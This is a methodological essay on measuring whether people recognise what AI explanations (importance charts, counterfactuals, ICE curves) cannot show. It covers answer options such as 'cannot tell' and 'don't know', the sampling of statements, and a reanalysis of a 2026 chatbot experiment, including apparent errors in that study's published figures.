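The salary experiments by Tešić and Hahn show why two control groups are better than one. In the second experiment, people who saw only the AI system's prediction gave significantly different recommendations from people who had heard nothing about AI. Comparing the explanation group only with the latter would therefore have mixed the effects of the prediction and the explanation. In a test of a medical model's explanation, one control group could see only the statements, and another could also see the patient's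 measurements and predicted risk.

The option "cannot infer from the explanation" makes no sense to people who have no explanation, so every group could instead have the option "cannot tell from the information on this page". For people who see only the statements, that is the right answer almost every time, even for statements that the explanation would support. If most of them still mark a supported statement as true, as they might with the one about lower glucose and BMI, that statement is a poor test of whether anyone has understood the explanation.

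### A plan for sampling statements

Statisticians often recommend treating test items, like participants, as a random sample. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, a review of such designs, warns that analyses can be seriously biased if they treat only the participants as a sample. According to *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments in which samples of participants*, the usual calculations of how many participants a study needs also fail, because they ignore variation between items.

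Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, objects to the emphasis on random samples and averages. He argues that five to ten carefully chosen items are often enough, and that researchers should plot the result for each. One of his examples is an experiment on whether it is more acceptable to reveal somebody's secret misdeed if the misdeed was intentional. Participants found it more acceptable on average across 20 pairs of stories, but nearly half the pairs showed no such effect. The largest effect came from the pair in which a man cut himself, either on purpose or while chopping vegetables. Simonsohn suspects that participants wanted to get the man help, which has little to do with punishing misdeeds.

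Both sides have a point. Researchers have to choose the kinds of undeterminable statement deliberately, because a random draw from all of them would consist mostly of claims like the one about Norway. They can then choose the details at random, so that their hunches don't decide which input or patient appears. *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined*, by Simonsohn, Andres Montealegre and Ioannis Evangelidis, proposes a similar combination called "Mix-and-Match", which divides possible items into groups and samples from each in a way that others can reproduce.

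For explanations, the groups can be the things people want to know. Each one becomes a template, and researchers use every template with every explanation. Here is how the answer key might look for a simple scoring model:

| Template | Local importance chart | Counterfactual | ICE curves | Displayed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [Input] did more than any other to move this score away from the average | Supported | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |
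| This person's [input] pulled the score below the average | Supported | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |
| Raising this person's [input] by [amount] would raise the score | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Supported | Supported |
| Changing [input] to [value] would bring this person's score to 50 | Cannot tell | Supported for the listed change | Supported | Supported |
| Raising [input] by [amount] would raise every applicant's score | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Supported |

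Each template is supported by at least one explanation and undeterminable from another, so its wording can't reveal the answer. Researchers can also calculate limit recognition and the false "cannot tell" rate from the same sentences. The 316-person chatbot experiment partly followed this design, with participants answering the same five kinds of question about two explanations.

Sharing statements also makes comparisons more precise. With eight versions of a template and a standard deviation of 0.15, the difference between two explanations tested on separate statements would have a standard error of 0.075 from the choice of statements. If the explanations share statements and four fifths of the variance is common to both, that part cancels and the standard error falls to about 0.034.

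The table also shows that the local importance chart and the counterfactual can be compared for limit recognition on statements about raising an input, whether for one person or for everyone. They can't be compared on statements about which input mattered most, because the chart shows this. An overall ranking of the two would depend on how much weight each template received, so researchers should report the templates separately and plot the individual statements within each.

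Statements about real-world causes should be treated separately, because none of these explanations can support them. Claims unrelated to the explanation, such as the one about Norway, are worth including only to check whether participants are following the instructions. A participant who marks the Norway claim "true" probably hasn't understood what "cannot tell" means or isn't reading.

Five templates with eight versions each make 40 statements, and using them with four explanations makes 160 judgements, too many for one person. *Implementing planned missingness in stimulus sampling designs* examines ways to use many items while limiting the burden on each participant. Each participant could judge two randomly chosen versions of each template for one explanation, or ten statements, while the group covers the full set. Anyone repeating the study should draw new inputs, patients and amounts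 for the same templates, so that the items are replaced as well as the people, as recommended in *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli*.

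## What people mean when they answer "cannot tell"

Suppose that four people read the refused loan applicant's counterfactual, that €10,000 more income would have secured the loan. They then mark the statement "Income was the main reason for the refusal". All four answer "cannot tell", which is correct, but for different reasons:

| Reason for answering "cannot tell" | Likely answer if "don't know" were also available |
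|---|---|
| "It gives one change that would have worked. It doesn't compare income with debt." | Cannot tell |
| "I don't understand what the €10,000 refers to." | Don't know |
| "I didn't want to spend long on it, and that looked like the safe choice." | Either |
| "I think it's true, but I'm not certain." | Don't know, or "true" with low confidence |

All four score a point for limit recognition, but only the person who mentioned debt has recognised a limit of the explanation. The false "cannot tell" rate can show that a group contains people like the other three, but not whether they were confused, rushing or unsure. A clearer sentence about the €10,000 would help someone who was confused, but not someone who was rushing.

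Response times can help identify hurried answers. In Xuan and colleagues' 200-person study, participants took 13.35 minutes on average to work through four explanations, eight statements, a graph-reading test and a set of personal questions, but the fastest took only 4.72 minutes.

### Noticing a gap that does not matter

People can also notice that information is missing and still be wrong to answer "cannot tell", as in this well-known puzzle. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The possible answers are "yes", "no" and "cannot be determined".

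The answer is yes. If Anne is married, she is looking at George, who is unmarried. If she is unmarried, Jack, who is married, is looking at her. Carroll (2009), in *Are You a Cognitive Miser?*, reports that over 80% of people choose "cannot be determined". A University of Toronto Magazine article on the psychologist Keith Stanovich also reports that over 80% answer wrongly. Both are popular accounts, so the figure is best treated as approximate.

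People can make the same mistake with explanations. Suppose that the bank's global importance chart has a bar for debt, and a caption says that the score is a weighted sum. The chart doesn't show whether debt raises or lowers the score, but the statement "Some change in this applicant's debt would raise the score" is still true. If debt lowers the score, paying some off would raise it, and if debt raises the score, borrowing more would. A participant who notices only that the direction is missing will answer "cannot tell" and be marked wrong, despite having seen a limit that many others overlook.

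The course handout *Cognitive Misers* says people get the puzzle wrong because they don't think through the possibilities. It adds that most people can think them through when they know they have to, for example when "cannot be determined" is not an option. Offering "cannot tell" may therefore lower supported accuracy by giving people a reason to stop thinking.

This may have happened with the counterfactual in the 200-person study. Participants had to infer that a glucose of 160 and a BMI of 35 would not have changed the result, because this change was smaller than the smallest one that would. Some may have noticed only that those values were not in the explanation. Researchers should analyse statements that require such reasoning separately from those that people can check by reading a value off a chart.

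### Why people who see the gap still answer "true" or "false"

School problems usually have answers, and pupils learn to expect one. IREM de Grenoble's *Quel est l'âge du capitaine?* describes how a team of French education researchers asked 97 primary school pupils how old a ship's captain is if the ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats. Of the 97, 76 used the numbers to give an age, though the team had expected children to consider whether the numbers suited the question. According to course notes from the Université de Lorraine, most answers were one of the two numbers (10 or 26), their difference (16) or their sum (36). The notes link such answers to rules that pupils absorb about schoolwork, for example that a problem calls for the technique they learned most recently.

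When the same question appeared in a Chinese exam, some pupils gave more inventive answers. Wu, reporting for the *South China Morning Post*, quotes one who reasoned that the captain must be at least 18 because minors cannot legally operate a vessel. Another answered 36, because the captain was narcissistic and the number of animals matched his age. The first pupil used outside knowledge to fill the gap. The second seems to have realised that sheep and goats have nothing to do with age, and made up a connection to have an answer. A teacher who saw only the number couldn't distinguish this pupil from one who added 26 and 10 without thinking.

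Unlike these pupils, participants in tests of explanations see "cannot tell" listed as an answer, but they may still assume that researchers would only pair a statement with a chart that shows whether it is true.

Research on child witnesses suggests that the form of a question also affects whether people say they don't know. In *Indicating when you do not know the answer* (Waterman, Blades and Spencer, 2004), 149 children aged five to nine watched a staged event and were then interviewed about it. Half the questions could not be answered from what the children had seen. The children did well on the answerable questions. On the unanswerable ones, they correctly said "don't know" more often to questions beginning with words such as "what" or "who" than to yes/no questions. They also said it more often when the interviewer had not been at the event.

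The question types probably differ because a yes/no question supplies possible answers, while "What was the man's name?" requires the child to invent one. True/false statements also supply answers. The effect of the interviewer's absence suggests that children are more willing to admit ignorance to someone who doesn't know the answer either. Participants in a test of explanations know that the researchers could look up what the model does. Adults are probably less sensitive to such cues than young children, but nobody appears to have measured how much the cues affect tests of explanations.

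Some participants may also use "true" to mean "probably true". In the 200-person study, the question was "do you think the following statement is true/false/cannot infer?" Someone who is 90% sure that a diabetes model treats a high BMI as a risk could reasonably answer "true" while knowing that the chart doesn't show it. The answer key counts that answer as overlooking a limit.

The Watson-Glaser Critical Thinking Appraisal, which many employers use in hiring, avoids this problem by offering five answers to its inference questions: true, probably true, insufficient data, probably false and false. A test of explanations could use the same scale, but researchers would have to decide how to score "probably true" when the correct answer is "insufficient data". It would be fairest to report such answers separately, because people who give them have acknowledged that the matter isn't settled.

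### What the change from four options to three lost

The 200-person study dropped the "Don't know" answer that Small and colleagues had proposed alongside "Can't say". This could distort the results in both directions. An unsure person who chose "cannot infer" for an undeterminable statement got credit for recognising a limit, and an unsure person who guessed "true" was counted as misinterpreting the explanation.

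The study's confidence ratings, from 0 to 100, give some indication of what participants meant by "cannot infer". A participant who chose it with a confidence of 90 was presumably making a judgement about the explanation, while one with a confidence of 10 probably meant "I don't know". However, when Xuan and colleagues checked whether unsure people favoured "cannot infer", they grouped participants by their average confidence over all eight answers. A generally confident person may still have been unsure about the one statement they marked "cannot infer". A better check would use the confidence rating for each "cannot infer" answer, which the published survey data should make possible.

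For the importance chart and the displayed model, participants who correctly answered "cannot infer" were significantly less confident than those who answered "true" or "false". Some of them may have been unsure and chosen the right option by chance. It is also harder to be certain that something is absent than that it is present. A reader can see from one bar that glucose matters, but has to understand the whole chart to rule out every way it might show the direction of an effect.

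Participants' average confidence in their answers about undeterminable statements was about 67 out of 100, so it is unlikely that most of the wrong answers were blind guesses. Many participants who answered "true" or "false" seem to have believed their answers, even if some would have chosen "don't know" had it been available.

### Should a test offer "don't know" as well?

One objection to offering "don't know" as an answer is that it measures caution as well as knowledge. *The don't know option in progress testing* tested this on 337 radiologists in training in the Netherlands. Each answered about 100 true-false questions with a "don't know" option and a penalty for wrong answers, then about 100 similar questions without the option or the penalty. Scores on the second part, used as a measure of knowledge, explained 27% of the variation in scores on the first part, after allowing for length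 of training. The tendency to choose "don't know" explained a further 8%. Trainees who knew more lost more marks by being cautious, probably because their guesses would more often have been right.

The test was also more reliable with the "don't know" option, meaning that its questions ranked people more consistently. Reliability averaged 0.74 with the option and 0.62 without it, where 1 is perfect. The option removes some random guesses, which add noise. However, everyone took the part with "don't know" first, so tiredness may have contributed to the lower reliability of the other part. Since the option and the penalty were always used together, the experiment also can't show what "don't know" would do in a test without penalties.

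McMahon, McClain and colleagues (2024), in *Re-Evaluating the Appropriateness of the "Don't Know" Response Option*, found a similar effect of caution among 396 school psychologists, speech-language pathologists and audiologists who took two tests about autism. They calculated each person's guessing rate, which is the share of questions not answered correctly that the person got wrong rather than marking "don't know" or leaving blank. This rate predicted test scores more strongly than any measure of training or experience. As one remedy, they replaced every "don't know" and blank with a random answer, which raised the average score from 54% to 60% on one test and from 87% to 89% on the other.

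That remedy would work less well for tests of explanations, because it relies on unsure people guessing at random when they have no "don't know" option. In these tests, they may favor "cannot tell" because it sounds like "don't know".

In *An experiment on the measurement of political knowledge in surveys* (2007), researchers asked people who had chosen "don't know" for their best guess. The guesses were statistically no better than chance, which suggests that "don't know" concealed little knowledge. Medical students may be different. *The progress test of medicine* describes an exercise in which students who had chosen the question mark, the test's version of "don't know", also marked the answer they thought most likely. Counting these answers raised the percentage correct, which the article treats as a sign of partial knowledge. The rise is weak evidence on its own, because blind guesses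 would also have added some correct answers.

The kind of participant may matter as well. Brown and Pope (2021), in *Mechanical Turk and the "Don't Know" Option*, found hidden knowledge among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay, but no sign of it on two survey platforms. They suggest that frequent attention checks have taught Mechanical Turk workers to avoid errors. Both large studies of explanations recruited through Prolific, a different platform, and required an approval rate of at least 95% on earlier work. People with such a record have a reason to avoid answers that might be wrong. A researcher who offers "don't know" on a platform like this should tell participants that their answers won't affect their pay or approval.

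*Estimating public opinion from surveys* argues that leaving out "don't know" can produce more random answers where people have little information, especially from the least knowledgeable. Most people taking a test of explanations are seeing that kind of chart or formula for the first time. In the 200-person study, a "don't know" option would probably have been most informative for the displayed model, because it was the hardest explanation.

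"Don't know" answers also help identify statements that many people find difficult. *"We Don't Know" Means "They're Not Sure"* (2021) examined 161 survey questions and found that the share of people answering "don't know" explained about half the variation in how confident everyone else was. If a third of participants choose "don't know" for a statement, many of the remaining answers are probably hesitant too.

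On balance, a "don't know" option is more useful in a test of explanations than in an ordinary exam. Without it, unsure exam takers make some lucky guesses, spread over all the answers. In a test of explanations, unsure people may instead choose "cannot tell", the answer that is supposed to show understanding.

A follow-up question can limit the drawbacks of a "don't know" option. Anyone who answers "don't know" then chooses the most likely of "true", "false" and "cannot tell", so researchers can score the test with or without these guesses. Suppose 39 people answer "don't know" to a statement whose correct answer is "cannot tell". If 13 of them then choose "cannot tell", they have done no better than random guessing. If 30 do, and few people make the same choice after a "don't know" on supported statements, many had probably noticed that the explanation didn't settle the statement but lacked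 the confidence to say so. Political surveys may underestimate how often this happens, because they ask people to remember facts, whereas people taking this test can reread the explanation.

### Wording and instructions

The labels should clearly distinguish the two answers. In everyday English, "Can't say" often means "I don't know", so the 2023 labels were easy to confuse. "Cannot infer from the explanation" is more precise, but "infer" is a formal word. "The explanation doesn't settle this" and "I'm not sure" would be harder to mix up.

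In the 316-person experiment in *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan and colleagues gave participants much stronger hints than in the earlier study. An introductory page said that the quiz would test "whether the explanation chart gives you enough information" to answer. The instructions beside each explanation began "Based *only* on this explanation", and every question offered "Cannot tell from this explanation". Even so, participants without the chatbot recognised only 28.7% of the local importance chart's limits and 16.4% of the ICE curves' limits. Clear wording evidently wasn't enough, though we can't tell how much it helped because the two studies used different explanations and questions.

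The reading paper of IELTS, a test for people who want to study or work in English, uses a similar set of answers. Candidates mark a statement "true" if it agrees with a passage, "false" if it contradicts the passage and "not given" if the passage contains no information on the point. For example, if a passage says a museum opened in 1923 and added a café in 1990, "The museum had a café when it opened" is false, and "The café serves hot meals" is not given.

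The exam, like natural language inference, relies on an ordinary reading of the passage, so candidates need not consider that the museum might have had an earlier café that closed. Gaps are also easier to find in a written passage, because a reader can search for a sentence about hot meals and find none. A chart has no sentences to search, and the length of a bar or the slope of a curve can be mistaken for the missing information. IELTS candidates often practise the format for weeks, while participants in a study of explanations may first see it in a scored question.

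Research with children suggests that preparation may help. Waterman and Blades (2011), in *Helping children correctly say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions*, interviewed six- and eight-year-olds about an event in their classroom. Instructions before the interview led the younger children to say "don't know" to more unanswerable questions. They still answered just as many answerable questions correctly, so the instructions did more than encourage them to say "don't know" to everything.

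Instructions don't always work so well. McWilliams, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Don't know responding in young maltreated children*, tried several kinds of instruction with maltreated children aged four to seven. Palo Alto University's summary of the findings, *Color coding, numbering, and "Wh"- questions in child interviews*, emphasises how hard it is to improve children's answers by encouraging them to say "don't know".

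In a second experiment by Waterman and Blades, children who first had the chance to describe the event in their own words gave more correct "don't know" answers to unanswerable yes/no questions, and the younger ones also answered more of the answerable questions correctly. Participants in a test of explanations could similarly write a sentence about what a chart shows before seeing any statements. This might help them separate what they have read from what they assume, although nobody seems to have tried it.

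Neither of the large studies of explanations included practice questions with feedback. A suitable set could use a bus timetable on which the 9:05 to the harbour arrives at 9:25:

- "The journey takes 20 minutes" is true.
- "The bus arrives after 10:00" is false.
- "The bus is the fastest way to the harbour" is impossible to tell from the timetable.

The puzzle about Jack and Anne could follow, to warn participants that a missing fact doesn't always matter. Practice questions should not involve importance charts or counterfactuals, because feedback on those would teach participants the limits they will be tested on. Giving the practice to a random half of the participants would show whether it improves their judgement or only makes them choose "cannot tell" more often.

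People's expectations about how often each answer is correct may also influence them. In the 200-person study, "cannot infer" was correct for four of the eight statements. Participants who expected the three answers to be equally common would have chosen it fewer than three times, so even a perfect reader who kept to that expectation would have missed about a third of the limits. The actual average was below two, so this expectation can only partly explain the result.

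Every page also paired one supported statement with one undeterminable statement, so a participant who noticed the pattern could have worked out one answer from the other. Researchers can prevent this by varying the mix from page to page and by telling participants that any number of the statements, including none, may be impossible to judge from the explanation.

### Asking people for their reasons

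The interviews for *Explanation Navigator* show why it is useful to ask people for their reasons. The answers alone would have shown that people's rankings from the ICE curves were unsupported, but not that people based them on how steep the curves were.

An online test can ask for reasons too. After someone answers "true" or "false", it could ask "What in the explanation shows this?" Someone who replies "Everyone knows that weight affects diabetes" has relied on outside knowledge, and someone who replies "BMI has a long bar" has misread the chart.

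When a participant answers "cannot tell", a better follow-up question is "What else would you need to know?" A participant who has noticed what the loan applicant's counterfactual leaves out can reply "How much debt counted". One who was confused or in a hurry will struggle to name anything relevant.

However, people can name a fact that is missing and still be wrong to answer "cannot tell". Those who get the puzzle about Jack and Anne wrong can truthfully say that they would need to know whether Anne is married. Asking them what they would answer if she were married, and what they would answer if she were not, would expose the mistake. In a test of explanations, participants could likewise say what they would answer if debt raised the score and if it lowered it. If the answer is the same either way, the missing information doesn't matter.

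Reasons take time to collect and classify, and people sometimes invent them afterwards. Asking for a reason may also make participants more careful with the next statement, which would raise their scores above those of ordinary readers. To avoid this, researchers can wait until a participant has finished the test and then ask the reason for one randomly chosen answer, showing the explanation again but not letting the participant change the answer. With 200 participants and eight statements, that would give about 25 reasons per statement, enough to reveal a common misunderstanding but too few to measure precisely how common it is.

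## Testing a remedy: the chatbot experiment of 2026

In 2025, Xuan, Sokol and colleagues proposed adding a complementary explanation that supplies the information readers are most likely to guess at when given only the first. For example, a local importance chart could accompany a counterfactual. The two explanations should neither repeat nor contradict each other.

A designer who pairs explanations in advance has to predict what readers will get wrong, but a chatbot can choose the second explanation to suit a reader's question. Xuan and colleagues built such a chatbot and tested it in their online experiment with 316 people. The nine people they interviewed had often kept their misreadings even after seeing all three charts together, so the chatbot also explains why the chart on the screen can't be used to answer the question.

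### How the chatbot works

Suppose someone looking at ICE curves asks which factor affected the score most. A language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, identifies what the person wants to know and checks it against the researchers' notes on ICE curves. The notes cover what the curves are for, how the method produces them and what people can't conclude from them. The chatbot explains why the curves can't rank the factors and then displays a local importance chart, which does rank them. The ICE curves stay on the screen for comparison.

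Ordinary code calculates the charts, so the language model can't make up the numbers in them, but it can still pick the wrong chart. Xuan and colleagues checked 100 of the participants' questions and found that the model had chosen a suitable tool for 83.

The design draws on research into refutation texts, which describe a common mistake, explain why it is wrong and give the correct account. These texts can change people's minds more effectively than the correct account alone.

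### The experiment

Each participant saw either local importance charts or ICE curves, under one of three conditions. In the first, participants had no chatbot, only a brief note on what the chart conveys. In the second, they used a restricted chatbot that explained why a question couldn't be answered from the chart but offered no other explanation. In the third, they used the full version. This made six groups of 51 to 54 people.

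Everyone began with two sample applicants. Chatbot users had to ask at least five questions about each, and they asked few more than that, averaging 11.4 in total with the restricted version and 12.1 with the full one. The chatbot was then withdrawn, and everyone answered five questions about each of two new applicants:

- Which two factors had the biggest impact on the score?
- Did a given factor help or hurt?
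- What would happen to the score if that factor changed?
- What single change would bring the score to 50?
- Does a given factor matter most, or have the same effect, for other applicants too?

These were multiple-choice questions, not statements to mark as true or false, and each included the option "Cannot tell from this explanation". Like the interview questions, some implied that the chart contained an answer.

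Four of the ten questions were supported and six were undeterminable. The importance chart supports the first two kinds of question, and the ICE curves support the third and fourth. The scores can show how the three groups with the same chart compare, but not which chart is more misleading, because the undeterminable questions differed between the charts.

| Chart | Group | Limit recognition | Supported accuracy |
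|---|---|---|---|
| Local importance | No chatbot | 28.7% | 67.6% |
| Local importance | Restricted chatbot | 49.7% | 79.2% |
| Local importance | Full chatbot | 65.7% | 80.4% |
| ICE curves | No chatbot | 16.4% | 75.7% (calculated) |
| ICE curves | Restricted chatbot | 34.3% | 71.6% (calculated) |
| ICE curves | Full chatbot | 60.6% | 89.1% (calculated) |

The calculated figures come from the published totals. For example, people with ICE curves and no chatbot answered 40.1% of all ten questions correctly, and (40.1 − 0.6 × 16.4) / 0.4 is about 75.7.

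For both charts, limit recognition rose significantly with the restricted chatbot and again with the full one. But users of the full chatbot missed more than a third of the limits a few minutes after asking about them.

### Did people learn the limits or learn to answer "cannot tell"?

About three quarters of people's questions to the chatbots went beyond the chart, so users of the restricted version would have read some form of "this chart can't show that" roughly nine times in six and a half minutes. They then took a quiz in which "cannot tell" was always an option. They may have learned what the chart leaves out, or only that "cannot tell" is often a good answer.

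The *Bad News* game mostly made players more suspicious of all headlines. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found that *Go Viral!*, a similar game, had the same effect when the true and false headlines were comparable.

The false "cannot tell" rate would help to separate the two possibilities, but Xuan and colleagues analysed only whether each answer was correct. With the importance chart, users of the full chatbot answered 80.4% of the supported questions correctly, so their false "cannot tell" rate was at most 19.6%. Their limit recognition was 65.7%, which is between 46.1 and 65.7 points higher than that rate.

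| Chart | Group | Limit recognition minus false "cannot tell" rate |
|---|---|---|
| Local importance | No chatbot | −3.7 to 28.7 points |
| Local importance | Restricted chatbot | 28.9 to 49.7 points |
| Local importance | Full chatbot | 46.1 to 65.7 points |
| ICE curves | No chatbot | −7.9 to 16.4 points |
| ICE curves | Restricted chatbot | 5.9 to 34.3 points |
| ICE curves | Full chatbot | 49.7 to 60.6 points |

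A greater readiness to answer "cannot tell" can't explain all of the improvement among users of the full chatbot. With either chart, even the lowest possible difference for these users is well above the highest possible difference for people without a chatbot.

People who used the restricted chatbot also seem to have learned something about the importance chart. Their range starts 0.2 points above the top of the range for people without a chatbot. That gap is small, but the ranges come that close only if every error on a supported question was a wrong "cannot tell" in one group and none was in the other.

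With ICE curves, the restricted chatbot may have taught people little more than to answer "cannot tell" more often. Limit recognition was 16.4% without a chatbot and 34.3% with the restricted version. Suppose that people without a chatbot also answered "cannot tell" to 10% of the supported questions, and users of the restricted version to 28%. Limit recognition would then be about 6 points higher than the rate of "cannot tell" answers to supported questions in both groups, and its rise would not reflect a better grasp of the curves.

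That is close to the worst case. In the 200-person study, a little over half of the errors on supported statements were "cannot tell" answers, by the reconstructed counts. If half of the errors in this experiment were also "cannot tell" answers, the differences for ICE curves would be about 4 points without a chatbot, 20 with the restricted version and 55 with the full one. For the importance chart they would be about 12, 39 and 56. So the restricted chatbot probably helped with both charts, though the published figures don't prove it for ICE curves. All these calculations also treat the percentages as exact, but with about 50 people in a group, each percentage could easily be off by several points.

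Participants' ratings of the charts are consistent with this. Among people who saw importance charts, those with the restricted chatbot were significantly less likely than those without a chatbot to find the chart detailed enough. Xuan and colleagues suggest that these people may have become aware of what was missing, but the chatbot's repeated refusals could also have lowered their opinion of the chart. Ratings of ICE curves did not differ significantly.

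### Totals that do not add up

Taken at face value, the calculated figures mean that the restricted chatbot lowered supported accuracy for ICE curves by about 4 points. A fall would be consistent with its users having started to answer "cannot tell" too often, but there are good reasons to doubt that the fall is real.

One of the printed figures for the restricted chatbot is probably wrong. Both chatbots worked in the same way when the chart could answer a question, so they should have taught people to read the curves about equally well. Xuan and colleagues also report that the full chatbot had no significant advantage over the restricted one on supported questions. Yet the calculated gap between them is 17.5 points, while the smaller gap of 13.4 points between the full chatbot and no chatbot was significant in groups of almost the same size. A total of about 51% for the restricted chatbot,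 instead of 49.2%, would remove the fall.

The discrepancies are larger for the importance chart. The printed total is about 5 points higher than the component scores imply without a chatbot, and about 4 points higher with the full chatbot. With the restricted chatbot, the printed total of 61.5% agrees with the component scores.

This affects which part of the remedy appears to matter more. By the printed totals, explaining the chart's limits added 12.2 points and supplying a second explanation added another 14.5. By the component scores, the gains were about 17 and 10. Finding out which figures are wrong would require the individual answers, because the differences between groups that the paper reports for the totals match the printed totals, and those it reports for the components match the component scores.

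The main statistical table contains another apparent slip. For the overall difference between the two charts, it gives a chi-squared statistic of 29.40 and a p-value of 0.589. These figures conflict, because a statistic that large would be overwhelming evidence of a difference, while a p-value that high indicates none. A statistic of 0.294 would produce that p-value, so the decimal point is probably misplaced. None of these errors undermines the finding that limit recognition was much higher with the full chatbot, but they make small differences in the results hard to trust.

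### What the chatbot groups were told

Every participant read that the quiz would ask whether the chart gave enough information. Chatbot users also saw a page that gave them the goal of identifying what the explanation "can or cannot provide". It suggested questions to ask, including whether a higher on-time payment rate would raise the applicant's score and whether the chart shows what matters most for all applicants.

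The quiz for the importance chart asked almost the same things about new applicants. A participant could have remembered that the answer to both was "cannot tell" without understanding why. Comparing limit recognition with the false "cannot tell" rate wouldn't reveal this, because someone who has memorised which questions the chart can answer will do well on both. A better check would be to ask a kind of question the chatbot hadn't covered, such as how often the AI system's predictions are right.

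The extra page also complicates the comparison with people who had no chatbot. Chatbot users had a clearer goal and examples of what to look for, and they spent over five minutes longer in the study on average. Any of these differences might have raised their scores regardless of what the chatbot replied. A fairer comparison group would read the same page and spend the same time trying to answer the suggested questions from the chart alone.

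It also makes the chatbot users' questions a poor guide to what people naturally want to know. Xuan and colleagues found that 77.5% of the questions went beyond the chart, and took this as a sign that people often look for information an explanation can't give. But the chatbot users had instructions to look for the chart's limits, and could click on suggested questions designed to reveal them.

The comparison between the two chatbots avoids these problems. Both groups read the same page and spent a similar time chatting, 6.4 minutes with the restricted version and 7.4 with the full one. Adding a second explanation raised limit recognition by 16.0 points for the importance chart and 26.3 for ICE curves. Xuan and colleagues suggest that the contrast between two explanations helps people see what the first lacks. For example, someone who believes the steepest ICE curve marks the most important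 factor may find that another factor has the longest bar in the importance chart.

### The missing chatbot

The experiment had no chatbot that supplied a suitable second explanation without mentioning the limits of the first. This leaves a gap in the results for limit recognition:

| | No second explanation | Second explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Limits not explained | Importance 28.7%, ICE 16.4% (no chatbot) | Not tested |
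| Limits explained | Importance 49.7%, ICE 34.3% | Importance 65.7%, ICE 60.6% |

The experiment did not test a chatbot that gave the second explanation without explaining the limits. If such a chatbot had done as well as the full one, explaining the limits would be unnecessary. If it had done no better than having no chatbot, a second explanation would help only people who already know why they need it. Research on refutation texts depends on the same comparison, between correct information alone and that information with a refutation.

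Xuan and colleagues left out this group because such a chatbot had often failed to correct misreadings in their interviews. But the interviewees had answered questions about each chart and defended their answers aloud before using the chatbot, while the online participants used it before they were tested. Preventing a mistake may be easier than correcting one that someone has just defended.

Other experiments give reasons to expect either result. In *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues, 2024), 200 lay people learned how a model predicted incomes. Some chose questions from a menu and read the answers in a chat window, while others read all the answers in one report. The chat group became better at predicting the model's decisions, although nothing warned them about the limits of the explanations. In *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*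 (2023), people had to choose the best of three neural networks that made identical predictions for different reasons, so they needed to read the explanations correctly. Talking freely with human experts helped them do so.

However, *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) warns that chatbots and dashboards can make people think they understand an AI system better than they do. A fluent chatbot that never mentions an explanation's limits might make people more willing to draw unsupported conclusions.

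It is also unclear whether people need a chatbot at all. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) gave 42 people charts from a deliberately weakened model of bicycle rentals. Some could ask a chatbot for help, and the others had a fixed set of written questions and answers. Neither group had this help during the test. The researchers found no difference in how well the groups predicted rentals, understood the model or identified where it went wrong. However, with so few people, the study was likely to detect only a large difference, and many participants made little use of the help.

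Written notes would be cheaper than a chatbot and would give every reader the same information. The quiz covered only three kinds of limit for each chart, so the notes could avoid the usual objection that a full list of an explanation's limits would be too long to read. For ICE curves, a note could say that they don't rank the factors, don't show whether a factor's current value helped or hurt, and apply to one applicant only. Comparing a group that read this note beside the curves with the chatbot group would show how much the conversation adds.

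## How the scores compare with other measures of understanding

Chatbot users scored higher than people without a chatbot, but this difference matters only if the scores reflect understanding. Researchers can't observe understanding directly, so they have to compare the scores with other evidence. People who understand an explanation should be more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, score fairly consistently across statements, and make better use of the explanation afterwards.

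### Confidence and ratings of ease

In the 200-person study, confidence averaged 72.4 out of 100 for supported statements and 66.7 for undeterminable ones, so people may have sensed a difference even when they answered "true" or "false" to the undeterminable ones. For the importance chart, confidence in the two kinds of statement did not differ significantly.

For all four explanations, people who got the supported statement right were significantly more confident than people who got it wrong. This is a good sign for the test, because people who were just guessing would have had no reason to feel more confident when they guessed right.

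Confidence was a poor guide to whether people had noticed an explanation's limits. For two of the explanations, people who missed the limit were more confident than those who noticed it, and for the other two, confidence did not differ significantly. If the ratings are read as percentages, participants overestimated their accuracy by about 9 points on supported statements and 39 points on cannot-tell ones. The scale wasn't defined as a probability, so the exact figures mean little. But a researcher who used confidence to identify people who had read too much into a chart would often pick the wrong ones.

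Participants also rated, on seven-point scales, whether each explanation was easy to understand and sufficiently detailed. Xuan and colleagues published the differences between the average ratings, which are shown here as points above the lowest-rated explanation:

| Explanation | Ease | Detail | Supported accuracy | Limit recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 2.26 | 1.07 | 85% | 24% |
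| Importance chart | 1.79 | 0.83 | 68% | 20% |
| Counterfactual | 1.39 | 0 | 53% | 39% |
| Displayed model | 0 | 0.44 | 50% | 27% |

The rankings by ease and by supported accuracy match, but the gaps differ in size. Participants rated ease after judging the statements, so a difficult statement could have made an explanation seem harder.

People rated the counterfactual lowest for detail and were best at recognising its limit, but averages can't show whether the people who found it lacking in detail were the ones who recognised its limit.

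### How consistent are four answers?

Xuan and colleagues give no figure for the reliability of a score based on only four supported statements, but their standard deviations allow an estimate. A common formula compares the actual variance of the scores, about 1.07, with the variance they would have if each person's four answers were unrelated, about 0.85:

reliability = 4/3 × (1 − 0.85/1.07) ≈ 0.3

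This reliability is low. If further statements were as consistent with one another as these, each person would have to judge about two dozen to raise it to 0.7, which researchers often treat as a minimum.

Researchers can still compare explanations when the scores have low reliability, because random differences between people largely average out over 200 participants. But low reliability makes the scores a poor way to rank individuals, and it weakens any correlation between the scores and another measure. A true correlation of 0.5 would appear as about 0.27, even if the other measure were perfectly reliable.

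Recognising limits was not a consistent skill either. The paper's statistical tests make it possible to reconstruct how people who recognised the counterfactual's limit did on the other explanations:

| Limit recognition for | People who recognised the counterfactual's limit | People who missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 48% | 9% |
| Importance chart | 29% | 15% |
| Displayed model | 26% | 28% |

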